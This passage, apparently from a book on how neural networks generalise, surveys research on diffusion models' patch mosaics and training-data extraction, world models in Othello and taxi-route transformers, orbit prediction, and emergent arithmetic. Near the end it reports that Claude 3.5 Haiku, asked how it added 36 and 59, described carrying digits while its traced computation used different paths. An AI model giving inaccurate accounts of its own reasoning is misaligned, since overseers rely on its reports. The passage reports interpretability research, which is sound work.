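D(y)ⱼ = Σ wₚcₚ, with wₚ proportional to exp( −‖yⱼ − p‖² / 2σ² ),

where yⱼ is the noisy patch around the pixel, p runs over every patch of every training picture, and cₚ is the central pixel of p. Each pixel moves towards the centre of whichever training patch best matches its surroundings, so distant parts of one picture can follow different training pictures. Translation symmetry alone would only allow the denoiser to shift whole training pictures. With locality alone, it could mix pictures, but every patch would have to stay in its original position.

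Kamb and Ganguli illustrate the result with the black and white training pictures and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The only condition on a finished picture is then that each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, because a pixel on the edge of a stripe shares its colour with six of the nine pixels in its patch, counting itself. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels whose edges wrap round, horizontal stripes alone allow almost 4.9 million different pictures, while the ideal denoiser could produce only two.

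To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on four collections of small pictures, showing handwritten digits, clothes, faces and the objects in CIFAR-10. They took nothing from the trained networks except the patch size, which shrinks as generation proceeds. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 when the formula accounts for all the variation between pixels. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the collection.

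The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves. Late in generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a sleeve however many sleeves there are elsewhere. This is strong evidence for the theory, because a formula that only captured what clothes generally look like would be unlikely to add the same extra leg or sleeve.

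Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For a CIFAR-10 network with attention, the patch formula's median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for the ideal denoiser that only copies. In many cases the network's picture looked like the mosaic, except that part of it formed a coherent object. The patch formula alone doesn't explain that coherence.

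Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the data rather than to convolution. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and even the best linear denoiser, which has no built-in convolution, relies mostly on nearby pixels. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Lukoianov and colleagues also showed that edits to the training pictures too slight for people to notice can change which pixels a network relies on. The survey reports that the most accurate formula so far combines the patch average with locality calculated from the data.

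Later work by Kamb and Ganguli also suggests that convolution isn't essential. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) found that patch formulas predict the pictures that diffusion transformers produce, with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, even though these networks are not convolutional. But the match was best after 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then slowly got worse, so for these networks the theory describes an early stage of learning.

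Hunt and colleagues also worked out that a patch denoiser starts to copy when a noisy patch carries enough information to identify a single training picture. For 50,000 pictures, that is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. A patch carries more information as the noise decreases during generation, so the patches have to shrink for the denoiser to avoid copying. The patches in trained networks shrink in this way.

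### Why training usually stops before copying begins

Kadkhodaie's networks copied when they had few training pictures, so neither locality nor a preference for wavy patterns rules out copying. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied when copying starts. They trained convolutional networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces and generated 10,000 pictures at many points during training. They counted a generated picture as memorised if it was more than three times closer to its nearest training picture than to the second nearest.

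The networks produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many training pictures they had. Memorised faces began to appear after about 300 steps for each training picture, which is about 300,000 steps with 1,024 pictures and almost 10 million with 32,768. With fewer than about 330 pictures, a network would start producing memorised faces before it produced good ones. Stopping training once the pictures look good, which machine-learning researchers call early stopping, therefore regularises the network, perhaps unintentionally.

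The delay before memorisation grew in proportion to the dataset even when Bonnaire and colleagues used every picture at every step, so memorising doesn't take longer with more data only because each picture comes up less often. Their explanation is that the ideal denoiser for a large dataset is a very jagged function at low noise levels, because a small change in the noisy picture can switch its answer from one training picture to another. Networks learn smooth functions first and need much longer to learn jagged ones. They confirmed the two separate timescales mathematically for a simple network with fixed random features. The regression networks that found a general method and later lost it went through the same two stages in the same order.

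Marion and Wu found the same proportional delay on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 to 16,384 pictures. They consider it largely settled that big generators seldom memorise because memorising so much data would take longer than anyone trains them. They think the more important open question is what the networks learn before they start to memorise. They also found that larger networks memorised sooner but produced better pictures before they did, which is hard to explain if networks generalise only because they lack room to memorise.

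Early stopping does not fully prevent generated pictures from becoming more like the training pictures. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this can happen while the loss on held-out pictures is still falling, when an engineer would see no reason to stop.

### Recombination and arithmetic

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that a mosaic is only recombination, and for small convolutional networks that seems largely right. The patch formula is a look-up table of fragments, close to the "stitching together" that Bender, Gebru and colleagues attributed to language models. The mosaics are new combinations, but the formula is enough to predict them.

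However, calling a picture a "recombination" is informative only if the patch size is specified, because every picture is a recombination of single pixels, and an exact copy is a single patch the size of the whole picture. The formula also predicts what a network draws without showing how the network calculates it. The network probably does not compare its input with all of the patches in CIFAR-10, which number about 51 million, one for each pixel of each training picture.

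A task that can't be solved with patches gives a clearer test. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a diffusion model to do addition modulo 23 in pictures. The letters A to W stood for 0 to 22. The network received pictures of two letters and had to turn noise into a picture of the letter for their sum. For example, C and E stand for 2 and 4, so the right answer is G. The training data contained 90 per cent of the possible pairs. Each missing pair was also left out in reverse order, so that the network couldn't answer by swapping the letters.

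With a single picture for each letter, the network grokked and eventually drew the right letter for almost all the unseen pairs. Each correct picture was a copy of a training picture, but training had not shown the network which letter to draw for these pairs. Similarity to a training pair is a poor guide to the right letter, because changing just one letter in a pair always changes the answer.

Kim and colleagues then looked in the diffusion model for the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found in a network trained on symbols. The model encoded each letter as waves at four frequencies, and its attention layer and the layer after it multiplied the waves from the two letters together. When Kim and colleagues projected the network's activity onto the directions associated with the correct answer, the trigonometric formulas for adding angles accounted for 87 to 96 per cent of the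 variation. This evidence is weaker than that of Nanda and colleagues, who removed individual frequencies, because it comes only from observing the activity. But it indicates that the model learned a procedure that is not in its training data, which contain only pictures of letters.

A harder version of the task used 256 handwritten examples of each letter. The original design failed, and making it wider didn't help. When Kim and colleagues added a layer that grouped different drawings of the same letter before the attention step, the network drew the right letter for 94 per cent of the unseen pairs.

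The researchers also tested when the network does the arithmetic. Partway through the 50 steps of generation, they replaced the unfinished answer with a wrong letter at the same noise level. The network could still turn it into the right letter if the replacement came early, but from step 20 onwards it never did and only removed the noise from the wrong letter. The waves in its activity faded at about the same time. The network therefore works out the answer in the early steps and spends the rest drawing it.

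So a diffusion model can learn more than how to mix patches. But the experiment used a very small network on a task with an exact rule, and Kim and colleagues leave open how far the result extends beyond modular addition. A commercial generator might use comparable procedures for perspective or shadows, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

### When generators copy their training pictures

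Large generators sometimes reproduce training pictures. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for copies in Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model trained on 160 million pictures. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 came out nearly identical. They compared these pictures with the training data and found 94 near-exact copies, then raised the total to 109 after checking by eye.

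Nasr and colleagues found copies of 109 training pictures among 175 million generated ones, but this isn't an estimate of how often the model copies in ordinary use. They searched where copies were most likely, which would overstate the rate, but counted only near-exact copies, which would understate it. For example, when they asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a recognisable portrait but didn't count it because it was not close to any training picture.

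Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. In the ideal denoiser's average, a picture that appears 100 times gets 100 times the weight, which may be why duplicates matter. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), which also extracted copies from the commercial generator Midjourney, notes that heavy duplication seems necessary for copying but not sufficient.

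An image generator can reproduce a training picture that appeared only once in its data. Nasr and colleagues tried the 500 most unusual pictures in the training data of Imagen, a Google model larger than Stable Diffusion, and recovered three such pictures. The same approach recovered none of Stable Diffusion's 10,000 most unusual pictures. They also extracted 23 of Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated pictures, a much higher rate than for Stable Diffusion. They attribute the difference between the models to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset, which fits what Bonnaire and colleagues later found in small networks.

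The prompt also affects whether a model copies a training picture. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced a near-exact copy of a portrait captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". Earlier work found that particular words in a prompt trigger the copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on this with a method that steers generation away from the memorised picture. A rare name may trigger copying because few training pictures go with it. If there is only one, the ideal denoiser for that name has no other pictures to average it with, so it reproduces that one.

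Small datasets make copying much easier to find. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million pictures. These included copies of 1,280 different training pictures, about 2.5 per cent of the dataset.

A network can also retain information about pictures that it doesn't reproduce. Nasr and colleagues used a model's loss on individual CIFAR-10 pictures to work out which ones had been in its training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this method identified 7 per cent of the training pictures when the model still generated poor images, and nearly all of them by the time it generated good ones.

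## Models trained on game moves and taxi routes

The diffusion model that learned modular addition had to work out one hidden quantity, the sum of two letters. A network trained only on lists of board game moves has much more to work out, because the legal moves depend on what is on every square. It might predict legal moves from statistics about which moves tend to follow others, or it might keep track of the board. Researchers call this kind of internal record a world model. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data.

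### Legal moves without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move. Each game was a list of up to 60 symbols, each giving the square where a disc was placed. The training data contained no boards, colours or rules, and nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. Training also did not reward winning, as it does for chess and Go systems that learn from self-play.

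Li and colleagues trained one network on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They checked how often each network's most probable move was illegal in games it had not seen.

| Training data | Illegal moves |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 93.29% |
| Championship games | 5.17% |
| Random games | 0.01% |
| Random games, none starting with C5 | 0.02% |

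Black has four possible first moves, so a quarter of all possible games start with C5. The network trained without those games still made almost no mistakes, and it can't have memorised the test sequences. (Even with all four openings, players can make the first ten moves in about 24.6 million ways, more than the number of training games.) Li and colleagues note that the network may still have trained on games that reached some of the same boards through a different order of moves.

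The error rate looks higher when measured by the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, rather than by its first choice alone. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that this probability stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58.

### Reading and editing the internal board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. A probe made from a small neural network got only 1.7 per cent wrong. But the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe might itself have computed the board. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, whose activity also contains information about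 the moves.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They adjusted the activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's most probable moves, and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have shown which moves are legal on those boards, so the network can work out legal moves for boards outside the training distribution.

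Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores the board in a simpler form than Li and colleagues had thought. Linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect black and white, whereas the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Suppose its activity contains a number s, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number t, which is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when s × t = 1. No linear probe can detect this, because it would need a sum a × s + b × t + c that is positive when s and t are equal and negative when they differ. The two sums with s and t equal add up to 2c, and so do the two with s and t different, so c would have to be both positive and negative.

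With the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with 75 per cent for black, white and empty. About half the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe could get about 75 per cent by recognising the empty ones and guessing the colour of the rest. The simpler code also made editing easier. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a single direction to the activity x at every layer,

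x′ = x + αv,

where v is the probe's direction for "mine" on that square and α sets the strength of the edit. This left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the earlier method. Erasing a disc left 0.02.

Later studies found similar internal boards in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Chawla and colleagues trained transformers on ordinary Othello together with a variant in which only the outermost trapped discs change colour. They could edit the internal board in one game using directions found for the other, almost as well as with that game's own directions. They also mixed ordinary games with games in which the symbols for the squares were scrambled. After the researchers rotated one internal board onto the other, the two matched almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.98,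 compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network's internal board therefore reflects the structure of the real board rather than the symbols in the data.

### One computation or many local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the moves and then the legal moves from the board. The editing experiments directly test only the second step, so they don't show how the network works out the board. An ordinary program would update the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time.

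According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the network's internals, the network combines many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the internal record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess, since a move at A4 may well have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the move might have trapped discs in another direction instead, and in some positions the rule gives the wrong answer until later layers correct it.

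The second step also seems to use local rules. The interim report counts 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and identifies 610 neurons that each detect one or more of these patterns for a particular square almost perfectly. Some other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corner moves are never legal in the first few moves.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules automatically. Short decision trees based on the board and the last move described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a given move legal. With squares near the centre left out, the probability of the move fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.8 per cent of positions where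 a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

One of these methods may be a shortcut. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than it works out the complete board. Most empty squares are legal by the end, so a simpler rule might be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, which suggests that it uses both methods. Singh and colleagues also point to *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which describes circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not fit the account based on local rules.

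A collection of rules may not be a lesser achievement than a single algorithm. A commenter on the interim report observes that a standard circuit for adding numbers in parallel also looks like a mass of unrelated local checks, and suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. A short description could generate the patterns that make moves legal, because they all follow from the requirement to trap a line of discs. Nobody has shown that the network's weights have a similarly short description, although *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that the network's directions for different squares share some structure.

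Either way, the network has a new procedure in the sense used here. Its training examples are lists of squares, and none of them shows a board, an owner for a disc or a rule for updating either. But a recoverable board does not show that the procedure is exact or compact. (Researchers have found similar collections of partial rules in language models that do arithmetic.)

### Taxi routes and detours

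An internal record can also be inconsistent and still be good enough for ordinary predictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picked columns at random would make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time without keeping track of anything.

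Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether networks treat two sequences that lead to the same state in the same way. In a city with a regular grid, going north and then east leads to the same corner as going east and then north, so the same onward routes should be possible after both. They sampled 30 continuations that the network rated as possible after one sequence. The network failed if it gave any turn in any of them a probability below 1 per cent after the other sequence.

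For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated turn-by-turn directions on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one network on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes under simulated variations in traffic, and one on random walks. For new pairs of start and end points, the first network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. They then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, and did the same with the moves made by Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The table gives the percentage of same-state tests that each network passed and the percentage of its routes or games that were valid throughout.

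| Training data | Same-state test | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Taxi, varied traffic | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Taxi, random walks | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Othello, championship | 0 | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Othello, random games | 98 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |

The shortest routes average about 40 turns, so if each turn has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, roughly a third of routes will contain a detour. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make the network fail. Yet a linear probe could read the current intersection from this network's activity 91 per cent of the time. A network can therefore have a readable internal state and still fail on unfamiliar sequences.

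The networks that coped best had trained on random moves. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so a network trained only on such routes has no examples of recovering from one. The random-walk network also trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route network and had 17 times as many weights. But size can't be the main reason for its success, because the network trained on varied traffic was just as large and did no better than the shortest-route network. As in the regression experiments, variety in the training data seems to matter a great deal.

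Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map contained flyovers above other streets and streets with impossible orientations. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

The network could score 50 per cent on the same-state test even if disagreements were rare. Thirty continuations of 50 turns contain 1,500 turns, so a disagreement on one turn in 2,000 would make the network fail about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the score rose to 79 per cent, and the network could still tell different states apart.

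*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) challenges the conclusion more directly. A map reconstructed from a network's routes can't show whether the network's own map is wrong or the network loses its place on a good one. The paper examined the internals of a network trained on random walks and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. Interventions confirmed that the network uses this map to navigate. On this account, a network can learn the streets without navigating them reliably, and someone following its directions would still end up on streets that don't exist.

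The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state formed a more consistent map than one trained to predict only the next turn.

The evidence from chess is less favourable. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess networks against an adversary that chose legal moves to lead them into making illegal ones. The adversary often succeeded, across many kinds of training data and many training methods. Linear probes could recover the board state from the networks, but that recovered state had only a limited causal connection with the networks' predictions. The strong result for Othello therefore can't be assumed to hold for other games, even when a probe can recover the board.

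### Orbits without Newton's law

The same data may also have several correct descriptions, any of which a network could learn. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Either description can predict where a planet will go next, but Newton's also applies to problems other than orbits.

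Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a network which had learned Newtonian mechanics should pick this up from a few examples. Its predictions were poor. When they used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

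F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The task itself may have been part of the difficulty. Light and heavy planets follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so it is hard to infer a planet's mass, on which the force depends, from its positions. But distance can be inferred from the positions, and three of the five formulas did not include it.

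Vafa and colleagues found a related weakness in networks trained on Othello. They took a network trained on a million games and fine-tuned it to output the board. When it got the board wrong, the legal moves on the wrong board often still matched those on the real one. They concluded that networks tend to group together boards with the same legal moves. This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, which tested whether a network uses a board to predict moves, not whether it can use the board for a new task.

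*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure with orbits to the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the positions during training so that the network would learn to tolerate its own small errors.

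They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short time Δt the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends on the current position. Fitting an ellipse works better with a long stretch of the orbit. The table shows how accurately linear probes could read forces and the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's activity, measured by R².

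| Past positions available | Forces | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the same kind of network can develop either description, depending on how much of the past it can use, just as networks trained on modular addition can learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm. The network with 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, so the force description offered no advantage. These results come only from probes, and no interventions confirmed that the networks use the information the probes detect.

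Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces, unlike one that fits curves, would generalise to situations far outside its training data. Their experiment gives some reason for doubt, because all their planets orbited a sun of the same mass. A heavier sun would produce a stronger pull at the same distance. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so the network limited to two positions could not detect the stronger pull.

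## Addition in large language models

The pretraining text of a large language model contains many sums and many lessons on how to do them, whereas networks trained on board games or taxi routes see only moves or turns. A model that adds correctly might be recalling the answer, following a lesson or using a method of its own. Addition is a good task for telling these apart because most lessons teach carrying, which researchers can compare with the model's internal computation.

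### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

Arithmetic became a standard example of an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected test results for models of many sizes in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern at 68 billion. Addition and subtraction with four or five digits needed the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

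Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates the jump. The tests gave full credit for an answer with every digit right and none for an answer with one digit wrong. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability

pᴸ.

When the chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises from 0.33 to 0.77. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily over the same range.

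| Chance of getting each digit right | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five digits right | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| All ten digits right | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average number of wrong digits out of five | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Digits are not independent, since one missed carry can spoil several, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones. Schaeffer and colleagues then asked four models from the GPT-3 family to add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many corrections each needed, performance improved smoothly with model size. The small models also did better than chance once the test had enough questions. A shorter test can miss this, because a model that gets one sum in 1,000 right will usually score zero on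 100 questions. Two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests.

This explains the addition curves well, and Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress. But the sudden improvement in exact-match accuracy can still matter, even if another score gives a smooth curve. A blog post, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares the model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete gradually jumps higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Many real tasks are similar because every step has to be right, and we often don't know how to divide a task into steps until somebody has solved it. We may therefore be able to predict a larger model's loss but not which tasks it will solve.

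Some thresholds also remain when performance is scored differently. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on a given test, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and a set of school maths problems in two languages), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about e⁻²·², or 11 per cent.

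The threshold remained for the exams when Du and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer. The maths problems, which are closer to addition, had only all-or-nothing scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, although not for arithmetic in particular.

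Abilities also appear in a fairly regular order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families on 91 short tasks, about once every 20 billion tokens of pretraining. It recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The models first learned to copy text, then to make simple changes to words, such as putting them in capitals. Facts about the world came later, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The order was similar even in models trained on different text, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Tasks that chained simpler ones together usually appeared no earlier than their parts. The order was much less consistent between models when Liu and colleagues defined success relative to each model's own best score.

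The dispute matters for forecasting, but the shape of the curve doesn't show whether a model has learned a new procedure, because a model that only stored more sums as it grew could also improve smoothly.

### Recalling sums and learning methods

There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so a web-sized text collection could well contain most of their sums. If models recall these sums, they should do better on the ones that appear more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Its pretraining text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number occurred. They then compared the model's accuracy on the most and least frequent tenths of numbers. They made the same comparison for pairs of numbers,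 based on how often the pair occurred close together. The pair was either the two numbers in the question or the first number and the answer. The table gives the results, in percentage points, when the prompt contained two solved examples.

| | Overall accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
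| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |

Even the rare numbers appear millions of times in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason should do about equally well on common and rare numbers, so the gaps in accuracy cast doubt on how far the model generalises. One exception was converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end. With eight examples in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect at this and the gap was very small.

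The gaps show that the model has no exact method that works equally well for every number, but not that it recalls answers. Small and round numbers are common in text, but they are also easy to calculate with, and people too find it easier to multiply by 10 than by 17. A model might also use a general method but represent rare numbers less accurately, and so make more mistakes with them. The much larger gap for multiplication suggests that GPT-J relied more on familiar cases for multiplication than for addition.

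Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind individual answers. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive. They estimated the effect with a formula instead:

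influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ.

Here ∇ℓ is the slope of the document's loss as the weights change, ∇f is the slope of the log-probability of the model's answer, and H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. Suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. To measure how much the 9 influences the weight itself, we let f be the weight, so ∇f is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and ∇ℓ is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence is 4. The 9 is a third of the data, so the formula predicts that removing it would lower the weight by 4/3. Removing it would actually lower the weight by 2, to 3. The estimate is poor because there are only three examples, and it would be very close with thousands.

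Ruis and colleagues compared questions of fact, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with short mathematical problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, which the models solved by writing out the steps. For each question they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. For the mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, a partial search of the sample found the answer to at least one step in less influential documents.

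The influential documents tended to show a method. For problems about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included some with the formula or a program for it in 16 of the smaller model's 20 problems and all 20 of the larger model's. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Superficially similar questions that needed no calculation mostly did not share influential documents in the way the slope problems did.

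The sample was a small part of the pretraining data, so it might have missed rare, influential documents containing the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also ignored fine-tuning data and left the attention layers out of their estimate of influence. Still, the study goes some way towards providing what Rogers and Luccioni said was missing, a method that relates an output to the evidence behind it. The results suggest that a model which writes out its working is applying procedures from its training text to new numbers, so its answers may be new even though the procedure is not. The model is more likely to use a different method when it gives the answer at once, with no written steps to imitate.

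### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a second network to imitate Claude's internal activity using units called features, each of which responds to something specific, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how the features affected one another while Claude answered 36 + 59. They published the results in 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on how networks work internally.

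Claude computed the sum along two paths at once. On one path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

In the school method, leaving out the carry would give 85. Claude's rough estimate of 92 takes the place of the carry by ruling out 85. Once the last digit is known, any estimate within 5 of the true sum is enough to identify it.

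The last-digit path does use a memorised table of one-digit sums, much as people do. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how it got the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process.

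The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that Claude was using the feature to work out the year. The researchers don't know how Claude recognises that such texts require addition.

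According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the imitation of Claude Haiku reproduced the model's activity with an error of about 22 per cent, so a trace can miss parts of the computation.

### Adding on a helix

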